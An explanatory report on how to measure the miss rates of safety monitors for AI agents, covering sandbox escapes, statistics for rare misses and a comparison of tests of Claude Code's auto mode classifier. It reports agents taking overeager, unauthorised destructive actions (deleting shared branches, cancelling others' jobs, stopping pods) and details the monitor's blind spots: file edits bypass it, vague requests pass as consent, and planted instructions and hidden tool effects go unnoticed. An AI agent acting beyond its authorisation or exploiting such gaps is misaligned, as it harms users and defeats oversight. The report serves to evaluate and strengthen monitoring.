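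A developer's argument that a system is safe depends on what the system can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that the developer of a weaker system could argue that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. The developer of a much more capable system would have to argue that its safeguards work or that it won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. A monitor's detection rate could be part of the evidence that the safeguards work.

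If a sandbox fails in one training run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of escapes, about one run in 10,000 will include an unnoticed escape. But if the 10% came from tests on ordinary misbehaviour, it could be much too low, because a model able to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitor misses half of real escapes, one run in 2,000 will include an unnoticed escape.

The developer therefore needs to test the monitor on cases where the sandbox has already failed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to escape its research environments. Each escape reveals a weakness in the sandbox and could also be used to test whether the monitor detects it.

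A safety case can work with a less precise detection rate than a ranking of monitors needs. If one run in 1,000 escapes the sandbox and the developer accepts at most one unnoticed escape in 5,000 runs, the monitor has to catch at least 80% of escapes, and it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 90% or 95%. Catching 45 of 50 test escapes wouldn't quite establish that minimum, because the 95% interval starts at about 79%. The sandbox's failure rate can also go out of date, so the safety case should specify which changes to the model, its tools or its environment require measuring it again.

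OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 29 September 2026, proposed guidelines for safety cases. The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

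OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI would have developers submit a structured safety argument before a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. The guidelines also call for live monitoring with a high detection rate.

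To support a claim that its monitor meets this standard, a developer would need considerably more than one percentage:

| Claim about the monitor | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Dangerous activity reaches it | Coverage, including after the sandbox has failed |
| It detects that activity | Detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of threat, at the threshold in use and on the current model |
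| Staff can act in time | Measured times from the action to the alert, the review and the stop |
| The results apply outside tests | How often the model recognises a test, and whether it behaves differently when it does |
| Investigators can check what happened | Records that neither the model nor staff can alter |

OpenAI's proposal addresses several of these problems. It recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, setting limits beyond which work can't proceed, and storing transcripts so that nobody can change them. It also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that scores its work during training, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to conceal its intentions from the monitor.

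In the September breach, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert. OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In a similar breach, almost all the delay would therefore come before the order, and a safety case would have to show that the model couldn't do serious damage in that time.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the September guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model strategically abandoned it. Those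 attempts would also give developers more real cases for testing their monitors.

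## How to estimate missed threats when real cases are rare

A safety case depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the monitor misses, but planted attacks, pilots and user reports can't supply that number. To find the misses that nobody planted or reported, reviewers have to search the actions that the monitor allowed, nearly all of which are harmless.

### Why reviewing alerts isn't enough

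Reviewing every alert gives the operator the monitor's precision but not its miss rate. Also reviewing a few unflagged actions helps estimate the miss rate only if the operator accounts for the small share of unflagged traffic that was reviewed.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary cancer-screening programme for 500 people. Most people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, which establishes whether they have cancer, but few people with a normal scan do:

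| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied people with normal scans represent 400 people with normal scans. Scaling up each group gives 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57%. Medical statisticians call the error in the higher figure verification bias, because the scan result influenced whose condition doctors verified.

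The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

A related error comes from checking positive and negative results in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung-scan study with 131 normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of those patients had the best available test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of disease. An operator makes a similar error if experts read every alert but an unflagged action counts as harmless when nobody complains. This makes the detection rate look too high.

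Scaling up removes the bias only if the people who had a biopsy resemble the others with the same scan result. It is also unreliable when there are few known misses. If only one of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, rather than five, the corrected detection rate would be 87%, and if none had, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it contained no known misses. A single miss would have reduced it to 70%.

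### The rule of three

When a sample contains no misses, an upper limit on the miss count is more informative than an estimate of zero. If a share p of the unflagged actions is dangerous, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n random samples contain no dangerous actions, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of dangerous actions is below about 3/n.

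Suppose a monitor checks a million agent actions and flags 4,000, of which reviewers confirm 100 as dangerous. The reviewers then sample 3,000 of the 996,000 unflagged actions at random and find nothing dangerous. The rule puts the dangerous share below 0.1%, which still allows up to about 996 misses. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 100 out of 1,096, or 9%. Larger samples raise this minimum:

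| Random samples, none dangerous | Misses still possible | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 996 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 270,000 | 11 | 90% |

The 9% is a worst case. The monitor may have missed nothing, but 3,000 samples are too few to tell. The last row slightly overstates the number of actions to review, because a sample that large includes much of the unflagged traffic. An exact calculation gives about 220,000 actions. At one minute per action, the review would take more than 3,600 hours, and many actions need longer because the reviewer has to read the surrounding session.

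AI reviewers could make audits of this size affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see posts that break the company's rules. Its AI labeller processes over a million items a day at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Agent sessions take longer to read than posts, but with a labeller that fast, mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

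### Reviewers' mistakes

A reviewer who mistakes one in 1,000 harmless actions for dangerous ones would make about 270 such errors in a sample of 270,000. If the monitor had missed 11 dangerous actions in total, the sample would contain about three of them. In the sample of 3,000, the reviewer would make about three errors. Each action in that sample represents 332 unflagged ones, so these errors would add roughly 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate.

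Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for this. If m is the share of items that the reviewer labels dangerous, f the reviewer's false-alarm rate and r the share of dangerous items that the reviewer recognises, then

true share = (m − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of m. In the audit above, f is nearly as large as m. The reviewer would label about 273 actions dangerous, and chance could move that number by 32 in either direction, so subtracting the expected 270 would not reveal the three real misses.

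Having a second person check the 273 finds would work better, and it would take little time compared with the original audit. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, fewer than one false find would remain on average. But Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false finds are usually borderline cases, so a second reviewer may well make the same mistakes.

Reviewers also miss real threats, and they tend to miss positive cases more often when those cases are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this tendency in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In their field experiment, reviewers missed fewer rare cases when the feedback they received contained a balanced mix of positive and negative examples and when they could give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

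If reviewers recognise only a share r of dangerous actions, the limit in the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). With r at 70%, the upper limit on misses based on the 3,000 clean samples rises from 996 to about 1,420, and the minimum detection rate falls from 9% to 7%. The operator can measure r by planting dangerous actions among the samples and counting how many reviewers recognise.

### Looking where misses are likelier

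An action that scores just below the monitor's threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scores near zero. The operator can sample high-scoring actions more heavily and then correct for having done so. If πᵢ is the probability that action i enters the sample, each dangerous action that the reviewers find counts as 1/πᵢ actions:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the dangerous actions in the sample

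If the labels are correct, this estimate is right on average even when the scores are poor. It requires the operator to know each action's probability of being selected, which must never be zero.

In the example, the operator might review 2,000 of the 6,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Suppose reviewers find ten dangerous actions in the high-scoring group and none in the rest. Each of the ten counts as three because only a third of that group was reviewed, which gives an estimate of 30 misses and a detection rate of 77%. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions would probably have contained none of those 30.

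But the upper bound on misses is now higher. By the rule of three, it is about 2,970 for the low-scoring group alone after 1,000 clean samples, compared with 996 for all unflagged actions in the original audit. If reviewers had labelled one action in the low-scoring group as dangerous, even by mistake, the estimate would have risen by 990.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which validated a model that finds pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, describes how one labelling error can distort a weighted estimate. If the researchers had sampled only 15 cases from one group, a single mislabelled case would have counted as more than 300 cases, and the result would have depended largely on one reader's attention. They therefore sampled 100. Their weighted sample still included only 27 true negatives. The model classified all 27 correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that this is too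 few to put a tight upper limit on its false-alarm rate. For a simple random sample of that size, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 11%.

Pinterest has used weighted samples daily for more than a year. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting in proportion to the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times wider than proportional weighting did. When they made the scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate remained essentially unbiased.

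Dividing the traffic into groups before weighting can protect against poor scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination on six datasets. On one with 342,035 cases and an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 3,160 random labels would have. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did 1.65 times better. But with 2,500 labels on the large dataset, weighting alone did about as well as the combination.

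However, an operator can't just divide the 270,000 samples by six, because errors in that dataset were about 400 times as common as 11 misses among 996,000 actions would be. The gain is also a reduction in the typical error of an estimate, and sampling more heavily in one place can weaken the worst-case limit, as it did in the example.

### Using a second monitor

Weighting by the monitor's own score works poorly for threats that the monitor never learned to recognise, since it may give them very low scores. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, demonstrated a similar problem in training. They first trained a classifier on examples of hate speech against Muslims but not against other religious groups. When they chose further examples to label based on the classifier's uncertainty, the final classifier detected only 2% of hate speech against the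 other groups. Choosing examples unlike those already labelled raised this to 55%. The second method's overall F1 did not differ significantly from the best method's, so overall F1 would not have revealed this gap in detection.

A second monitor built on different data or principles can point reviewers to missed threats that the first monitor would rank low. In the best of six tests in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a second check caught 81% of the unsafe items that a safety classifier had passed.

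Suppose the second monitor flags 1,000 of the 996,000 actions that the first allowed, and reviewers confirm 20 as dangerous. The first monitor therefore missed at least 20 dangerous actions, so its detection rate is at most 100 out of 120, or 83%. To estimate the actual rate, the operator has to know what share of the first monitor's misses the second one catches. If it catches 80%, there were 25 misses and the detection rate is 80%. If it catches 10%, there were 200 misses and the rate is 33%. The two-source estimate from user reports has the same weakness when both sources find the same easy cases.

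The operator can avoid this assumption by also sampling actions that both monitors allowed. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a medical version of this method for several screening tests. That version uses the share of verified patients who have the condition to estimate how many unverified patients have it. With two monitors, the operator would make a separate estimate for each combination of verdicts. Both monitors will allow most traffic, so the operator still needs the rule of three to bound how many misses could remain in that group.

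### Combining human and AI labels

An operator can use an AI reviewer's labels on all the traffic without assuming that they are correct. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to detection rates. Let h be the detection rate according to human labels on a small sample, s the rate according to the AI's labels on the same sample, and a the rate according to the AI's labels on all cases. The combined estimate is

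h + ω(a − s)

where the data determine the weight ω. If h is 75%, s is 85%, a is 80% and ω is 1, the estimate is 70%. The AI's labels suggest that the monitor did 5 points better on the sample than it does overall, so the method lowers the human estimate by 5 points.

In simulations with 1,000 human labels, this method never made the estimate less precise than human labels alone, and it helped more when there were more unlabelled cases. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But positive cases were common in those simulations. When threats are rare, a random human sample may contain no dangerous actions, which leaves h undefined (zero divided by zero). The operator could sample suspicious cases more heavily to find dangerous actions, as long as every case keeps a known chance of selection.

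Other recent methods also reduce the number of labels needed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) chooses which cases to label and reports low-error estimates of a model's performance, with a running indication of how well the method is working. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the AI judge's error rates into the estimate. Its gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias. These methods still depend on human labels, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) holds that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment.

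### Pooling results

An operator can also collect samples over a longer period. If every week resembled the example, with a million actions, 100 confirmed dangerous ones and 3,000 clean samples, the operator would need 90 weeks to show a detection rate of at least 90%. By then there would be 9,000 confirmed cases and at most about 996 misses.

The calculation gives an average over all 90 weeks, and the monitor, the agent and the attackers will probably all change during that time. A monitor that detected 97% of threats in the first year could be much worse by the end without bringing the average below 90%. Pinterest pools over a week, which is short enough for a recent change to show.

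Companies could collect the samples faster by pooling them. Nine companies with similar traffic and the same monitor would need ten weeks. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous and report clean samples as well as incidents, since incidents alone don't show how many actions the companies checked. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing, including about incidents, among the main obstacles to monitoring deployed AI.

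Before relying on these estimates, the operator can test the audit with planted attacks. If the monitor misses 300 of 1,000 planted attacks, the audit's estimate of missed attacks should rise by about 300. A sample of 3,000 random actions would contain only about one of the 300, so this test is more useful for weighted audits. A rise close to 300 shows that the audit's sampling and arithmetic work for attacks like the planted ones, but the audit could still miss real attacks with much lower scores.

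### A period without serious alerts

If a monitor raises no serious alerts for a month, there may have been no threats, or it may have missed them all. If there were N dangerous actions and the monitor detects each one independently with probability d, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − d)ᴺ. The number of misses that could plausibly lie behind the silence therefore depends on d:

| Detection rate | Most dangerous actions it would miss completely at least 5% of the time |
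|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If there is good independent evidence that the monitor detects 90% of a certain kind of attack, a month without alerts is fairly strong evidence that there were few such attacks. Without that evidence, a month without alerts doesn't show whether there were few attacks or the monitor missed many. This inference also fails if the dangerous actions resemble each other, because one attacker with a method that the monitor can't recognise could repeat it hundreds of times.

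In a month with no confirmed detections, an audit can still put an upper limit on the number of misses, but it can't narrow down the detection rate, because even one miss would make that rate zero. An operator who finds no dangerous actions in a random sample of 270,000 out of a million can say that the full million probably contained no more than about 11. That limit is more useful than a percentage for deciding whether the system is safe enough to keep running.

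If a monitor raises no alerts at all, not even the usual false alarms, that is a reason to check whether it is working. Most likely, actions no longer reach the monitor or its verdicts are getting lost. The operator can test this within minutes by planting a few obvious attacks.

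## Whether different tests agree about Claude Code's auto mode

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic measured the lowest rate and a group of university researchers measured the highest, but each test used different dangers. One of Anthropic's tests recorded which of the same known dangerous commands people and the monitor each caught, so it can also be used to check how well user reports serve as evidence.

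### How auto mode works

When auto mode launched, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode makes these decisions instead:

| Action | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and anything that the user's own narrow rules permit | Allows it |
| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Allows it |
| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Sends it to the classifier |

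Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them later in version control, which records changes to the code. Anthropic also suspends any personal rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code when a user switches to auto mode, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of these rules is incomplete.

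The classifier first compares an action with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or disabling security logs. It then checks whether any exceptions apply, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier also has to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents.

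A separate probe scans what the agent reads, including web pages, files and command output, for instructions planted by an attacker. If something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning for the agent but doesn't block anything. The classifier never receives the material the agent reads. An attack therefore succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite the probe and the classifier then accepts the resulting action.

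When Anthropic added the agent's prose and tool outputs to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at detecting overeager actions. With only the agent's commands as input, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. The company recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that its classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with a few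 exceptions.

The classifier changed during this period. By August, it could check whether the agent was about to send code to a public or a private destination, and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Anthropic had also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets externally, that auto mode is designed never to approve. Results from March or April may not apply to the version that became the default.

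### Anthropic's results in March

Anthropic tested the two stages of the classifier on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Number | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also cleared dangerous actions that stage one had flagged. Stage one missed 18 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, and stage two let through another 39. Stage two also accounted for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate on overeager actions. Both stages must flag an action to catch it, so a perfect stage one would still leave a miss rate of about 11% on overeager actions if stage two stayed as accurate as before, while a perfect stage two would leave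 6.6%.

Both stages read the same input, so missing information can't explain why stage two cleared actions that stage one had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

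The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so it can't be a simple count. Averaging several runs could produce such a figure, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and the classifier may be worse at detecting them. The published figures also start at stage one, so they don't show how many dangerous file edits bypassed the classifier.

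Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic employees' work, and customers' work may differ. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier checked 26 actions in a typical session, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce denials in about 10% of sessions even if every action was harmless.

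### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with unclear scope. Its 128 prompts asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied in how explicit the request was, how many targets it could cover and how serious a mistake would be. The permitted targets sat beside similar ones that the agent had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with the same ticket number.

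Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the team ran each prompt once and examined 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Bypassed it as file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%. The 93 file edits that never reached the classifier raise the miss rate, but many of them result from how the team built the simulation. It represented files in cloud storage as entries in a project file, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited that project file directly. In most real projects, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. The bypass matters more where project files control running systems,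 and Ji and colleagues give the example of infrastructure configuration.

The task of deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. On the other tasks, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. So neither the bypass nor this one task explains most of the miss rate.

Branch deletion is the closest match to Anthropic's example of what auto mode is designed to block. All the branch deletions in the stress test went through the classifier, which missed 17 of the 22 unsafe ones. The sample is small, and some of the prompts concerned local branches rather than those on the shared server. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust design examples as evidence of how a monitor performs.

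Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule to decide what the user had authorised, counting an action as safe only if every target matched the ticket, owner and environment in the request. The rule makes the labels consistent, but a reviewer might read some requests more broadly. For example, some prompts asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", and the rule still permitted the agent to cancel only the user's own. The classifier also doesn't receive the list of jobs the agent found, so it may be unable to tell who owns them.

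Claude Opus applied the rule to each action. A person checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues reversed the six disputed labels and found that the miss rate fell only to 79.6%. That understates the possible effect of labeling errors, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. But even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

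The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 without permission checks. Each prompt was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### People and the monitor on the same commands

In August, Anthropic reported a comparison between auto mode and 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company had recruited for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic published enough counts to work out the overlap:

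| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits Anthropic's data from ordinary use, where people approve 97% of permission prompts. The testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. The study therefore supports the claim that auto mode is safer than approving prompts out of habit, but it doesn't compare auto mode with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

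The 89% may also be higher than the detection rate in real use. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the classifier probably didn't have to decide whether a vague request covered them, which was its main weakness in March. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 sessions tested the classifier on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this study.

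### A check on user reports

These results also test the two-source estimate from user reports, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Suppose a developer knew only which commands auto mode had blocked and which ones the testers had refused, and treated the testers' refusals as user reports. Auto mode caught 137 of the 143 commands that people caught, or 96%. The developer would then estimate the total as

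937 × 143 / 137 ≈ 978

There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89% of them. The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimate of how many commands neither the testers nor auto mode found is much less accurate. Together they found 943, so the developer would conclude that they had missed about 35, when they had missed 110. The developer would also estimate auto mode's miss rate at about 4% instead of 11%.

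The estimate is too favourable because auto mode did better on the commands that people noticed. It blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused (137 out of 143) and 88% of those they approved. If the cases were independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 96% figure is about 91% to 98%, which excludes 89%. The evidence is weaker if many sessions used the same command.

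Real user reports could be more misleading, because the study left out subtle cases such as quiet copying. Users also tend to report damage after it happens, while the testers had to recognise the danger beforehand. The same problem could affect Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, which were in the test set because someone noticed them.

### Evidence from live sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. By its grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm here means damage at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

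These percentages cover flagged sessions only, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and each produced 63 with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions that were flagged.

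Users also chose their mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where serious harm is possible. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Longer sessions give the agent more chances to do harm, so the lower rate in auto mode may understate its advantage. Anthropic reports that the gap between modes held at every level of severity, which makes it less likely that work on live infrastructure alone explains it.

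The model that graded the sessions could also bias the comparison towards auto mode. If the grader, like the classifier, treated vague requests as consent, it would miss many of the harmful actions that the classifier had allowed. It would miss a smaller share in manual sessions, which would contain a wider mix of unauthorised actions, including obvious ones. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgements, so the size of this effect is unknown.

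Anthropic also describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units that run software on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases show that auto mode can catch serious actions in real work, but Anthropic selected them as successes, so they can't help estimate how often auto mode misses such actions.

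### Attacks by hired testers

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier, and kept others secret for a second test. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Results on the secret attacks are better evidence that the improvement applies to new cases, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to them. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of the secret attacks, it would now miss about 8%. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of attacks or the false-alarm rate after the changes, so part of the improvement could come from making the classifier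 stricter.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario may all fail for the same reason. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the upper limit is about 4% of scenarios.

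Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That would be two of 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Because the agents resisted almost every attack, auto mode had almost nothing to catch, so this test can't measure its detection rate.

In the same scenarios, OpenAI's auto-review measurably reduced successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, from 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access to 42 of 720 (5.83%). More attacks succeeded against Codex than against Claude Code. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model that was not among those tested.

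Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack that these tests did not include. The security researcher Johann Rehberger said the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

Anthropic commissioned this work and chose which results to publish. The missing counts and false-alarm rates are among the results an outsider would most need. Anthropic's role doesn't make the published results wrong, and both companies kept some or all of their attacks from Anthropic.

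### Harm hidden in a project's tools

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with several other systems. It used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and replaced the classifier's model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so its results apply more to auto mode's design and rules than to the product customers use.

On SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks that can lead to harm, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval system. Wu and colleagues also extended an existing benchmark to create YoloFS-Ext, in which a tool already in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. On YoloFS-Ext, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without an approval system. These differences can't be attributed entirely to auto mode, because the software around the agent also differed between the two conditions.

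Wu and colleagues paired every dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext with a safe version in which the user makes the same request and the agent runs the same command, but the tool does no damage. Auto mode blocked the relevant command in four of the 102 dangerous tasks and four of the 102 safe ones, so its decisions did not indicate which tools were dangerous. It receives the command that starts the tool but may not receive information about what the tool does.

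Wu and colleagues then kept Claude Code, the agent and the approving model the same, but ran each command in a sandbox first and gave the approver a report of the command's effects. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the new approver blocked only two of the safe twins. The team designed both this approver and the extended benchmark, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the approver. Still, the comparison is good evidence that most of auto mode's failures on these tasks came from missing information, which more reasoning about the same commands wouldn't supply.

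### Why the miss rates differ

The main tests that give a miss rate for the monitor measured different things:

| Test | Type of danger | Dangerous cases | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% on separate traffic |
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% on separate traffic |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 142 | 81% | 20% |
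| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | No figure |
| Apollo Research, August | Synthetic attacks | No figure | 7% after improvements | No figure |

Counting only the actions that reached the classifier lowers the April test's miss rate from 81% to 70%, so coverage explains only 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81%. A software update is unlikely to explain the rest, because those two tests took place within weeks of each other. An update could explain some of the difference between the April and August results, but so could the clearer dangers in the August study.

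The type of danger probably explains much more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had authorised. Most of the misses Anthropic examined among its own cases also involved this judgement. The two tests therefore agree on the classifier's main weakness, but not on how often it leads to a miss. The same choice of cases helps explain the high false-alarm rate in April, since actions close to the limits of a request are harder to recognise as harmless than routine ones.

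Different definitions of authorisation may add to the difference in results. In Anthropic's test, the overeager actions were ones that an employee refused or someone later flagged, while Ji and colleagues counted every departure from their fixed rule. An employee might not object if an agent cancelled a colleague's abandoned job, but the cancellation would be unsafe under the rule.

The miss rate a particular customer should expect depends on their mix of dangerous actions, so none of these figures gives it directly. If auto mode misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 81% of ambiguous ones, it misses 18% overall when one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous and 46% when half are. Nobody has published this mix for real users.

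### A common test

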